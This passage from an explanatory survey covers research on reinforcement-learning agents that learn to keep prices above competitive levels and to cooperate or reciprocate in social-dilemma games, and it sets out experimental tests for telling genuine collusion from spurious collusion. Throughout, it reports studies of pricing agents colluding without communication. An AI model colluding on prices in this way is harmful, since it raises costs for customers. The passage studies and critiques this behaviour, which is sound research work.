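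In the main experiment of 2020, two Q-learners sold similar but not identical products, each at a unit cost of 1. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculate in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), a critique of the experiment, that sellers who considered only the current period would settle at a price of about 1.47, and that a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. The agents chose among 15 prices, from just below 1.47 to just above 1.93. Each agent's state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and stopped each one when neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

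They measured the joint gain by

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit at competitive prices and $\pi^M$ the profit at monopoly prices. Competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. Two agents reached 0.85 on average, three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56. These are large joint gains, but they leave open what keeps the prices high.

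### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues used a forced-deviation test, in which the researcher makes one trained agent act against its policy once and records how the others respond. They made one agent cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most given the rival's current price. Both agents then followed their learned policies again.

The rival cut its own price in the next period. Prices then climbed gradually, and in most cases the low-price phase ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lowered the forced agent's total discounted profit. If both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, and the forced agent lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

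Calvano and colleagues argue that the recovery in prices is more than a disturbed system drifting back to its resting point. After small forced cuts, both agents went below the forced price before raising their prices again, and a system that was only drifting back would not move further away first. Across the range of learning settings, harsher responses also correlated with higher profits (0.76).

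They also removed the conditions that collusion needs. Agents without memory can't respond to a price cut, and these agents earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Agents with a low discount factor have little to fear from a response that comes later. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, of which the grid could account for about 12. (It rose a little again at still lower values, which they put down to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

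### High prices without retaliation

However, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had trained Q-learners that had no memory, or cared only about current profit, and the agents still settled on prices well above cost. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the agents explore.

They used a simpler market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who pay up to 2. The agents again chose from 15 possible prices, and they ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Some agents explored at random, at a rate that declined over time, as in the 2020 experiment. Others had optimistic initial values, meaning every entry in the table began higher than anything the agent could earn. Such an agent always picks the price with the highest entry, earns less than the entry implied and lowers it, until a different price has the highest entry. It therefore tries many prices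 without ever choosing at random.

Without memory, the randomly exploring agents almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher. At one step higher, about 1.16, undercutting lowers an agent's profit because half the market at a margin of 0.16 is worth more than the whole market at 0.07. The agents with optimistic initial values settled at much higher prices, although they could not retaliate either.

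An example with made-up numbers shows how agents can get stuck. In it, the agents have no memory and a discount factor of 0, so each entry is an estimate of the profit from one price. All entries start at 1.2, and the learning rate is 0.3.

1. Early in training, an agent tries 1.41 five times, each time while its rival happens to be cheaper. It sells nothing, and the entry falls to 1.2 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.20.
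2. The agents also try low prices, where even a seller with the whole market earns little, and those entries fall too.
3. Both agents arrive at 1.50. Each earns 0.25 there, and the entry for 1.50 settles at 0.25.
4. A price of 1.41 would now earn 0.41, but its entry still stands at 0.20. The agent corrects an entry only when it chooses that price, and it no longer has a reason to choose this one.

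If the agent tried 1.41 just once at random, its entry for that price would rise to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.26, which is more than 0.25. The agent would then undercut its rival regularly. The rival would sell nothing at 1.50, so its entry for that price would fall and it would look for another price in turn. With enough random exploration, this continues until prices are close to cost.

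Banchio and Mantegazza analysed a related trap in the prisoner's dilemma, where their memoryless agents moved between cooperation and defection. Suppose two such agents have nearly equal estimates for the two actions, both higher than continued mutual defection would yield. If defecting looks slightly better, both defect and earn 25 each (with the payoffs used earlier). The estimate for defecting then falls fast, because the agents correct it in every round, while the estimate for cooperating hardly moves. Soon cooperating looks better, and both agents switch. They earn 48 each until a few exploratory defections, which earn 50 against a cooperator, raise the estimate for defecting again.

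The estimates are coupled because what one agent earns from an action depends on which action the other agent's estimates currently favour. In Calvano and colleagues' summary, the estimates slide along the boundary between cooperation and defection, which is possible because each agent updates one value at a time and updates the value of defecting faster. This lasts only if agents rarely explore at random. Agents that explore more, or start from neutral estimates, learn to defect.

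When agents had a memory of one period, the two kinds of exploration still gave different results. Agents with optimistic initial values charged high prices even when the discount factor was close to 0, and in those cases they did not punish forced price cuts. Agents that explored randomly priced competitively at low discount factors. At high discount factors, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished forced price cuts.

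The trap is partly a feature of simple Q-learning. Agents that update all their estimates at once are less prone to it, but they need market information to work out what other prices would have earned. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agents that learn a policy directly may also avoid it, and cite work by Frick in which such agents learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learners. Many agents in Clean Up and Harvest also learn a policy directly, so they may be less prone to the trap, though Calvano and colleagues tested only pricing.

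### The same price pattern without deterrence

The case for genuine collusion depends heavily on the forced price cut, but den Boer and colleagues object that policies that do not support cooperation can produce the same pattern. They reduce the market to a high price (1.93) and a low one (1.47). Each firm earns 0.3375 per period if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low price. A firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 0.3679, and its rival earns 0.1180.

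Suppose that firms A and B both charge the high price, except that both charge the low price after a period in which A alone did so. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, A gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304 in that period. In the next period both firms charge the low price and A loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146. Then both return to the high price. The cut leaves A worse off overall if its discount factor is above about 0.27. The episode then meets all the test's criteria, including a response, a loss for the deviator and a return to high prices.

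But A never responds when B undercuts it. B could earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375 by always charging the low price, and it charges the high price only because it has failed to learn this. Incentives therefore restrain only A. A researcher could detect the problem by forcing B to cut its price as well, since the cut would raise B's profit.

The objection shows that the price pattern is not proof. It is less clear how far it undermines the 2020 results, because one-sided pairs of this kind should have been detectable there. The two agents in each session had the same design, so in such a pair, a forced cut would hit the unprotected side and be profitable about half the time. Fewer than 5 per cent of forced cuts were profitable, so such pairs probably made up less than a tenth of the sessions.

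Calvano and colleagues also had better evidence than the price pattern, because they knew each agent's complete policy and could calculate the best possible reply to it. In about half of the sessions of their main experiment, both agents were playing a best reply along the path that prices took. Averaged over all sessions, the agents lost only 0.2 per cent of their payoff by not playing a best reply. Den Boer and colleagues answer that a small loss suggests at most that the agents are near an equilibrium, not that the equilibrium is collusive. But the sessions in equilibrium had an average profit gain of 0.85. If an agent charges far more than the competitive price and still can't do better, the rival's response must be making undercutting unprofitable. So incentives seem to have kept prices high in roughly half of the sessions.

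The two-price simulations of den Boer and colleagues gave more mixed results. In about 43 per cent of 1,000 runs, both agents ended up following an equilibrium policy that punishes defection, and in nearly 4 per cent both ended up always charging the low price. In the other 53 per cent, the policies were not in equilibrium, yet both agents charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. A good part of the joint gain in these runs was therefore not supported by an equilibrium, even though the agents explored at random and could remember the last period.

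### Agents that punish themselves

In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 forced-deviation test, the agent forced to cut its price often kept it low after regaining control, even though its rival's price had still been high. They suggest that the agent anticipated the punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes agents that behaved similarly when no punishment was coming.

Each of Courthoud's agents saw only its own last price, so it could not react to its rival. In 100 simulations with five possible prices, these agents ended closer to monopoly prices than to competitive ones. When Courthoud forced one of them to undercut, the rival did not change its price. In what he calls self-punishment, the forced agent cut its price further in the next period, earned less than before, and then raised it again.

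It persists because the agent almost never tests the alternative. Late in training, an agent might explore once in a thousand periods, so two exploratory moves in a row have a one-in-a-million chance. A single exploratory cut earns a good profit but puts the agent in the state "my last price was low", where its learned policy is to charge even less. The poor profits that follow lower its estimate of the original cut's value. If it cut once and then priced more sensibly, it would find that undercutting is profitable. Courthoud notes that these agents would count as colluding under Harrington's definition, since they have a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes low ones, but that others may disagree. In the terms used here, they fail the incentive condition, since no other agent's response makes undercutting costly.

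Courthoud then developed a retraining test. He froze one trained agent's policy and made the other agent explore from scratch. The retrained agent found a more profitable policy, whether or not the agents could see each other's prices. In a control case, the frozen agent always charged the competitive price, and retraining did not improve the other agent's policy. Courthoud concludes that an improvement after retraining is a sign of collusion. According to his summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the new policies are usually, but not always, more competitive than the old ones. He also proposes a less demanding version that retrains an agent on data from its own past, using its exploratory moves as natural experiments.

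The test distinguishes high prices from competitive ones, but it doesn't distinguish genuine collusion from spurious collusion. An agent with a stuck estimate of 1.41 would also do better after retraining. In fact, an improvement is evidence against genuine collusion, since it means the agent had been missing a chance to earn more. This result is hard to reconcile with the very small losses that Calvano and colleagues calculated for agents that could see each other's prices. Courthoud's settings had fewer prices and stronger competition between the products, which may explain part of the difference.

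### Where the dispute stands

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, goes further and argues that even where punishment occurs, it is not what keeps prices high. Punishment and high prices both arise because the agents experiment at the same time. Early in training, each agent estimates the value of its prices while its rival is also choosing at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the most profitable price against a random rival in the 2020 market is about 1.58, above the competitive price of 1.47. As both agents stop exploring together, their mistaken estimates persist, and neither finds the profitable price cut.

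As evidence, Lambin reports that the memoryless version of the 2020 experiment also produces prices above the competitive level, but Calvano and colleagues had reported almost no such effect. An independent replication of the memoryless version with identical settings could settle the disagreement.

Even if Lambin is right about agents without memory, agents with memory could still depend on retaliation. Simultaneous experiments may have raised their prices, and the threat of retaliation may now keep them high. A researcher could test this by editing one trained agent's policy so that it no longer responds to price cuts, and letting the other keep learning with plenty of exploration. If the second agent starts to undercut, the threat of retaliation had been keeping its price high; otherwise, retaliation was probably incidental.

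Epivent and Lambin found that agents of the 2020 type also cut their prices after a rival *raises* its price, which harms nobody but the rival. Calvano and colleagues accept the finding and call it puzzling, but maintain that the collusion is genuine, because some textbook strategies also punish any departure from the agreed price. That is a fair defence of the economic term, but a weaker one of the everyday word "punishment", which implies that the other party did something wrong. An agent that lowers its price after any unfamiliar event would behave the same way.

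Chica and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, derive conditions under which Q-learners' high prices rest on policies that punish a price cut, and others under which they rest on what the paper calls naive collusion. Only the punishing policies can be an equilibrium, unless the high price is already an equilibrium in a single period. According to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*, simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji also found two mechanisms that gave trading programs above-average profits without communication, so the profits alone would not show which mechanism produced them.

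The critics now put more weight on practical relevance. In a new version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but too slowly to matter to a firm. *Management Science* published this version online in June 2026, as reported in the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). In their earlier calculations, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything earned after period 165 makes up less than 0.1 per cent of a firm's discounted profit, whereas the agents of 2020 needed at least some 400,000 periods to settle. This is a strong argument about the danger to customers, but it has little bearing on whether agents cooperate once they have finished learning, which is what matters when researchers call trained agents in a game cooperative.

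The critics' other demand, which also applies to games, is that colluding agents do well against reasonable competitors of a different design, not only against others of the same design. They tested Q-learners against Exp3, a rule that keeps no memory of the rival's prices and chooses each price more often the more it has earned. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a Q-learner facing another Q-learner obtained 49 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Facing Exp3, it obtained 26 per cent and Exp3 obtained 62 per cent. (The levels depend on the price grid, but Exp3 kept its advantage on other grids.) Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, take up this problem by treating the choice among pricing strategies as a game in which agents may have to adapt after training. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), outcomes varied greatly when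 people and pricing agents shared a market.

### Agents that share one policy

Each pricing agent in these experiments had its own table. In multi-agent games, designers often train a single network instead and give every agent a copy, which saves computation and lets the copies learn from each other's experience. The copies may see different parts of the map, but given the same view, they choose the same action or assign the same probabilities to the possible actions.

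Agents that share one policy can behave alike without having agreed on anything. Suppose every agent in Harvest turns away from a patch when three apples are left. A spectator might think the group has settled on a rule, but if the agents share a policy, the spectator has seen one rule several times, and the match is no more surprising than two calculators giving the same sum.

Sharing can also change what the agents learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one policy always choose the same action if they receive the same view and make the same random choices during exploration. Each earns 48 when they cooperate and 25 when they defect. They never receive the payoffs of 50 for exploiting a cooperator or 12 for being exploited, so they learn that cooperating is better. Judged only by their scores, they would appear to cooperate perfectly, but an outsider who defected against one of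 them would earn 50 in every round because the agent would not have learned to respond to defection.

Most training set-ups do not match the copies so exactly. If each copy explores separately, the copies encounter the missing payoffs and learn something different. A shared policy can also contain a rule for responding to defection, which gives each copy an incentive to cooperate. Shared parameters therefore do not rule out cooperation, but a study should report them because they explain how agents can behave similarly without coordinating.

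To find out how much of the cooperation shared parameters explain, the researcher can replace one copy with an agent trained separately in another group. If cooperation survives, it did not depend on the copies being identical. If it collapses, the cause could be the loss of matching parameters or an unfamiliar partner. A second replacement, with an agent from a group whose members each had their own policy, can help to separate these explanations. The researcher should then try the same swap within that group's own population to see how much disruption a stranger causes when the agents never shared parameters.

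### Tests for a claim of cooperation

Comparing what the group earned with what it would have earned if its members had acted selfishly is enough to show joint gain. Researchers should use more tests than the forced price cut before claiming that incentives sustain the cooperation.

| What the researcher does | What should happen if incentives hold cooperation in place | What a failure suggests |
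|---|---|---|
| Train new groups that cannot remember others' actions, or that value only the present | Cooperation mostly disappears | Agents are stuck with wrong estimates |
| Force each agent in turn to defect | The others respond, and every deviator loses | The incentives restrain only some agents |
| Freeze the others and search for the best reply, including defections that last several steps | The agent can gain little or nothing | Self-punishment, or some other missed opportunity |
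| Remove the others' response and let the agent go on learning | The agent begins to defect | The response occurs but is not what keeps the agent cooperating |

Clean Up and Harvest make some of these tests harder. Defection in Clean Up is a series of actions rather than a single one like a price cut, so the researcher has to decide how long to impose it. The other agents may also take a while to respond, and they may respond because there are fewer apples, not because an agent has stopped cleaning. The researcher can separate these two causes by keeping the apples growing artificially while the agent forced to defect is idle. The best reply is also harder to find. Calvano and colleagues could calculate it exactly from a table with 3,375 entries, but for a neural network the researcher has to train an opponent, and a failure to find a better policy may only mean that the training was too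 short.

Agents could pass all of these tests without a shared intention, because a threat of retaliation is enough. Evidence for a shared intention would have to come from cases where serving the common goal does not increase the agent's own reward. For example, a researcher could stop one agent from doing its part of a joint task and see whether its partner takes over that part for no extra reward. Even then, the partner might help out of habit because helping was rewarded in training, so the test would need a kind of help that the agent had no chance to learn.

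## Reciprocity and team formation

An agent can keep its partner cooperating by answering defection with defection, and people do much the same. Psychologists call it reciprocity when people repay help with help and harm with harm. Reciprocity is direct when people respond to how someone has treated them, and indirect when they respond to how that person has treated others. A shopkeeper reciprocates directly if he gives a customer credit because she has always paid him, and indirectly if he does so because she has always paid the butcher next door.

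An unconditional cooperator would give credit to anyone. When everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators and reciprocators look the same, since either kind earns 48 a round with a partner of its own kind. A researcher can tell them apart by pairing the same agent first with a partner that always cooperates, then with one that always defects, and counting how often the agent defects against each. A reciprocator defects more against the defector, while an unconditional cooperator never defects. To test for indirect reciprocity, the researcher lets the agent watch a partner deal with others before the two play each other.

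### After a single defection

An agent that remembers only the last round needs a rule for four situations. Three well-known policies fill them in as follows.

| What happened last round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Only the agent itself defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
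| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger, which here looks back only one round, cooperates only if both players cooperated in that round. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 48 or 50 points, which count as a win, and changes its move if it earned 25 or 12.

Suppose two players with the same policy have been cooperating, and a researcher forces one of them to defect once. The next table gives the payoffs, with the forced player's first.

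| | Forced defection | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50, 12 | 12, 50 | 50, 12 | 12, 50 |
| Grim trigger | 50, 12 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 50, 12 | 25, 25 | 48, 48 | 48, 48 |

Under tit-for-tat, the player forced to defect returns to its policy and copies its partner's cooperation, while the partner copies the defection. They keep swapping roles, for an average of 31 points each. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the player forced to defect does so again because it has just won 50 points, while its partner switches to defection because it has lost. Both then earn 25, so both switch back to cooperation.

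With a discount factor of 0.9, the forced player's total from the defection onwards is 320 under tit-for-tat, 275 under grim trigger and 461 under win-stay-lose-shift. All three are less than the 480 the player would have received without the defection, so all three policies give a player a reason to cooperate.

Only tit-for-tat fits the everyday idea of reciprocity in every row of the first table. After exploiting a partner that cooperated, a tit-for-tat player cooperates, much as a person might make amends. The other two policies keep defecting, even though the partner has done nothing wrong. If a win-stay-lose-shift player defects once by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it never stops defecting, because each defection earns it 50. People often call this policy forgiving, which fairly describes how it recovers from mutual defection, but it has no rule against exploiting a cooperative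 partner.

### Learning programs and people in the same dilemma

Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learners with people in 12 versions of this game, combining their three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners for each setting and then recorded how often they cooperated over another 1,000 rounds. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game continued after each round. Earlier laboratory experiments had covered eight of the versions, so Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the other four. Each participant played up to 15 games, with a partner redrawn from a group of ten for each game.

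The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices under the baseline learning settings, with people first and Q-learners second.

| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.35 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. The widest gap is at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the Q-learners almost never. Theory doesn't explain the Q-learners' failure, because with a reward of 40, cooperation between two grim-trigger players is stable at any discount factor above 0.4.

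At the same reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is 41 points but not statistically significant. The standard deviation across the Q-learners' runs was 45 points, so many pairs must have cooperated nearly always or nearly never. There were also only six groups of people to compare them with.

The comparison also depends on how much the agents explore. Under the baseline settings, an agent would try each entry in its table about 20 times during training through random moves alone. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, the Q-learners came out slightly ahead of people in two versions, by 2 and 4 points, both at a discount factor of 0.95. With a memory of two or three rounds as well, they were ahead in three versions, by up to 14 points. But in most of the others, heavy exploration reduced their cooperation or left it at zero. At a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9,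 cooperation fell from 39 to about 20 per cent. People have no exploration setting, so no value is obviously right for the comparison.

Exploration can also help cooperation without relying on reciprocity. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' choices change the environment. Moderate exploration keeps agents from becoming fixed on defection, which helps preserve the good environment on which the value of cooperating depends. With the right amount of exploration, cooperation can become the only outcome on which learning settles.

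### Cooperating only after mutual defection

When a Q-learner remembered one round, Kasberger and colleagues could read its policy from its table. They had to estimate people's policies by finding the mixture of known strategies that best fit the players' choices, allowing for occasional mistakes. In the four versions with the new participants, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83 to 95 per cent of the human players. Some Q-learners also learned tit-for-tat, but hardly any learned grim trigger. Many learned win-stay-lose-shift, which people did not use.

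With a reward of 48, the Q-learners' most common policy at the two higher discount factors was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. At a discount factor of 0.95, 64 per cent of the agents had learned it. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their cooperation rate is 50 per cent and they average 36.5 points a round.

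This isn't reciprocity, as the test with two fixed partners would show. Against a partner that always cooperates, a win-shift-lose-shift agent soon defects in every round. Against one that always defects, it cooperates in every second round. It therefore cooperates more with the defector than with the cooperator, the reverse of what a reciprocator does. If agents with this policy were mostly paired with each other, their cycle produced about half of all cooperation in that version of the game.

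The policy can arise in much the same way as the cycles of Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless Q-learners. Both agents defect in every situation at first, until cooperating starts to look better to both at nearly the same time. But these agents remember the last round, so they learn to cooperate only in rounds that follow mutual defection. They still prefer to defect in the other situations, and the cycle repeats.

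An agent in this cycle would gain by defecting when its partner cooperates, because it would earn 50 instead of 48 and the partner would defect in the next round anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9 and correct estimates, cooperating at that point is worth about 371 and defecting about 373. But the agent's estimate for defecting depends on the value it assigns to a situation it rarely visits, in which it alone has defected. The correct value there is about 359, and an estimate 2.3 points too low, an error of less than 1 per cent, makes cooperating look better and can sustain the policy. With a reward of 32 for mutual cooperation, defecting gains 18 points instead of 2, and the policy almost never appeared. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5 per cent or more in every round, fewer agents learned the policy, though some still did. Similar estimation errors keep prices high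 in spurious collusion.

The results so far come from pairs that stayed together throughout training, whereas people in the laboratory changed partners. Kasberger and colleagues also trained Q-learners in groups of ten, with new partners after each game. Cooperation fell below 10 per cent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with rewards of 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger, which the fixed pairs had hardly ever learned. Restarting the game with the same partner changed little. The arrangement closest to the human experiments thus widened the gap in cooperation between Q-learners and people. It also changed which policies the Q-learners learned, so whether they seem forgiving or unforgiving depends on how they are matched. Groups of ten also took longer to train, and Kasberger and colleagues leave open how much of the change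 this explains.

### Reciprocity in the reward

Tit-for-tat needs a single action called "cooperate" to copy, and games such as Clean Up have none. In 2019, a team at DeepMind put reciprocity into the agents' reward instead. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents, which they called innovators, alongside imitators, whose intrinsic reward was

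$$r_{\text{int}} = -(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2.$$

N measures how nicely an agent has behaved, with older acts counting for less. In Clean Up, it is a count of recent cleaning. If the innovator's score is 6 and the imitator's is 2, the imitator's penalty is 16, before a scaling step that keeps the term in proportion to the other rewards. An imitator with a score of 8 has a penalty of 4, so exceeding the innovator's score also reduces its reward.

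In a second version, the imitators learned what counts as nice. A neural network estimated how much each of the innovator's actions changed the imitator's expected future reward. Eccles and colleagues checked this network in Coins, a two-player game. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The network correctly distinguished taking the other player's coins, which it gave an average score of −0.35, from everything else, which it scored close to zero.

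In both versions, one innovator and four imitators collected far more apples in Clean Up than five selfish agents did. The innovator went to the river from time to time, and several imitators followed and cleaned too. The imitators were designed to reciprocate, so the finding is that the innovator, whose only reason to clean was to get apples, learned to clean when the agents around it matched its behaviour.

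Two further experiments help to explain this. Agents with only a term for copying the innovator's choice of actions did no better than selfish ones, so mimicry alone does not explain the effect of reciprocity. When Eccles and colleagues let several copies of a trained innovator continue learning without imitators, cleaning soon declined. The imitators had evidently kept the innovator cleaning. However, removing them also left several selfish agents where there had been one, each with more opportunity to leave the cleaning to others. A better comparison would replace the imitators with agents that clean just as much as they did, whatever the innovator does. If the innovator then stopped cleaning, that would show it had been responding to the imitators' reciprocity.

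A later design comes closer to the idea of owing someone a favour. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, gave each reciprocating agent a running balance. The balance rises by the amount a partner's action improves the agent's expected reward, and falls by the amount the agent's own action improves the partner's. The agent's intrinsic reward at each step is the existing balance multiplied by the effect of its action on the partner.

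Suppose a partner's action raises the agent's expected reward by 3. If the agent then does something worth 2 to the partner, it receives 3 × 2 = 6 and the balance drops to 1. If the partner's action had instead lowered the agent's expected reward by 3, the balance would be −3, and the agent would also receive (−3) × (−2) = 6 for harming the partner by 2. The imitators match a partner's level of niceness without keeping such a balance. Zhou and colleagues report that their agents drew purely self-interested learners into mutually beneficial behaviour.

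### Reciprocity from uncertain relationships

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents without programming them to reciprocate. In each training episode, he divided them into random groups whose members shared rewards in random proportions. One agent might receive 0.6 of its own points plus 0.4 of its partner's, while an agent in a group of its own received only its own points. The agents observed these proportions with random noise, and the amount of noise varied between agents. In the final tests, Baker removed both the sharing and the noise, so each agent was rewarded only for its own points and could observe this accurately.

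Baker's prisoner's dilemma gives each agent 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets −2. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own score by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, whatever the partner does. In a single round, an agent gains by cooperating if its own points carry less than two thirds of the weight in its reward. An agent that can't observe its weights clearly may learn something about them from its partner's behaviour, since a partner that cooperates has probably observed that the two share rewards.

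Agents trained without sharing learned to defect against each other, while those trained with random, uncertain sharing learned to cooperate. The cooperative agents also defected more often against a fixed defector than against a fixed cooperator. In one analysis, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if this difference was at least one defection over ten rounds, a lenient standard.

Cooperation depended on differences in what the agents knew. When Baker gave all agents identical noisy readings, they learned no reciprocity and defected. When their readings differed but were equally uncertain, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Having agents sometimes play older versions of the policy during training also helped, because it exposed them to more varied behaviour.

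These results show that reciprocity can develop in agents that are not rewarded for it. But the agents may only be using a partner's moves to work out whether it is a friend or a foe, rather than repaying them. Baker gives a similar explanation, and an informal observation of his supports it. In most of his games, agents in the selfish test did better when he told them that their relationships were uncertain and changed nothing else. A researcher could test this explanation by varying only the stated uncertainty and measuring the response to one forced defection. If the response grows with the uncertainty, the agents are treating the defection as information. If it stays the same, they have probably learned retaliation as a general rule.

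In Clean Up and Harvest, uncertainty made no difference. Random sharing was enough for the agents to reach high total rewards, so reciprocity may explain little of their cooperation there.

Baker also tested for indirect reciprocity in groups of three, in which two agents played in each round and all three could watch. He kept one agent out of play until the last round, then matched it with a partner it had watched but never played against. The agent defected much more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained without reward sharing, or with reward sharing but no uncertainty, did not learn to do this.

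A harder test required a longer memory. An agent first played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a constant defector, and finally played against both. The cooperative partner might well have defected in response to the defector, so its latest move could be misleading. The best agents cooperated up to 60 per cent more with the cooperative partner than with the defector, but they needed frequent practice against old policies and were far from perfect.

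Indirect reciprocity can also develop among agents that never share rewards. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents to play a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In the simplest version, an agent sees only its partner's last action, which may have been toward a different agent. It can learn to be a cooperator, a defector, a "retaliator" that copies the partner's last action, or a "reverser" that does the opposite. When the agents could also choose their partners, mutual cooperation spread.

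When Son and colleagues showed agents in this version each partner's identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions, even though recognising each other might be expected to help agents reciprocate. Their explanation is that a defector that sees only one past action can't tell a cooperator from a retaliator, so it often picks a partner that retaliates. Once it can recognise individuals, it needs to learn about only one agent it can exploit, while a popular cooperator has to learn how to deal with many exploiters. When agents saw the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent again, and identity no longer made a clear difference.

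### Teams and minimal groups

Baker found that the same training also led agents to form teams. In the game Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the one it chose gains 1. Agents trained without shared rewards formed no teams and earned nothing. Those trained with random sharing formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode, even though an agent could gain points by leaving its partner. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she gets 2 points from the new partnership and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, or 3 in total instead of 2.

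In Oasis, a more complex game with simulated physics, three agents compete for food that can support only two. They can attack each other, and an agent that dies loses 100 points and must wait at the edge for 100 steps. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among agents trained without sharing. When agents were trained with random and uncertain sharing, the same agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. Baker interprets this as a coalition of two against one.

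That may be right, but an agent returning from the edge faces two others that have had the food to themselves for 100 steps. If each of them attacks whoever approaches from outside, the same agent will keep dying even if neither is attached to the other. A researcher could test this by pausing an episode, moving the excluded agent next to the food with full health, putting one of the supposed allies at the edge with little health, and seeing whom the third agent attacks. A loyal agent would attack its old enemy, so an attack on the former ally would mean that position or weakness determined the target.

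A team can be loyal without showing in-group favouritism as social psychologists understand it. In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. Psychologists call these minimal groups because the members shared nothing but a label. Each boy then allotted money to other boys, whom he knew only by a number and a group, and could give none to himself. The boys gave more to their own group, and often accepted a smaller sum for it if that put it further ahead of the other group.

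Baker's teams differ from minimal groups in this respect. An agent in Prisoner's Buddy stays with its partner because the partner has chosen it before and will probably do so again, which would earn the agent 2 points. During training, agents in the same group also shared rewards. Payoffs alone could therefore explain an agent's preference for its team, and Baker did not give his agents any group label that was unrelated to payoffs.

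To test for the kind of favouritism Tajfel found, a researcher would colour half the agents red and half blue, reassigning the colours at random in every episode. Colour would have no effect on rewards or abilities. The researcher would then compare how agents treat partners of their own colour and partners of the other colour when they first meet, before the partners' conduct can influence them. The colours should be present during training, because a network could respond in almost any way to an input it has never seen.

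A self-interested learner would probably come to ignore colour, but it might not if, for example, colour helped agents to coordinate. In Prisoner's Buddy, "choose someone of your own colour" narrows the search for a partner, and once others follow this rule, colour affects payoffs. A plain prisoner's dilemma with assigned partners is therefore a better setting. Repeating the training many times would also help to distinguish a convention from in-group bias, because a convention could just as well favour the other colour in some runs, whereas Tajfel's boys favoured their own group.

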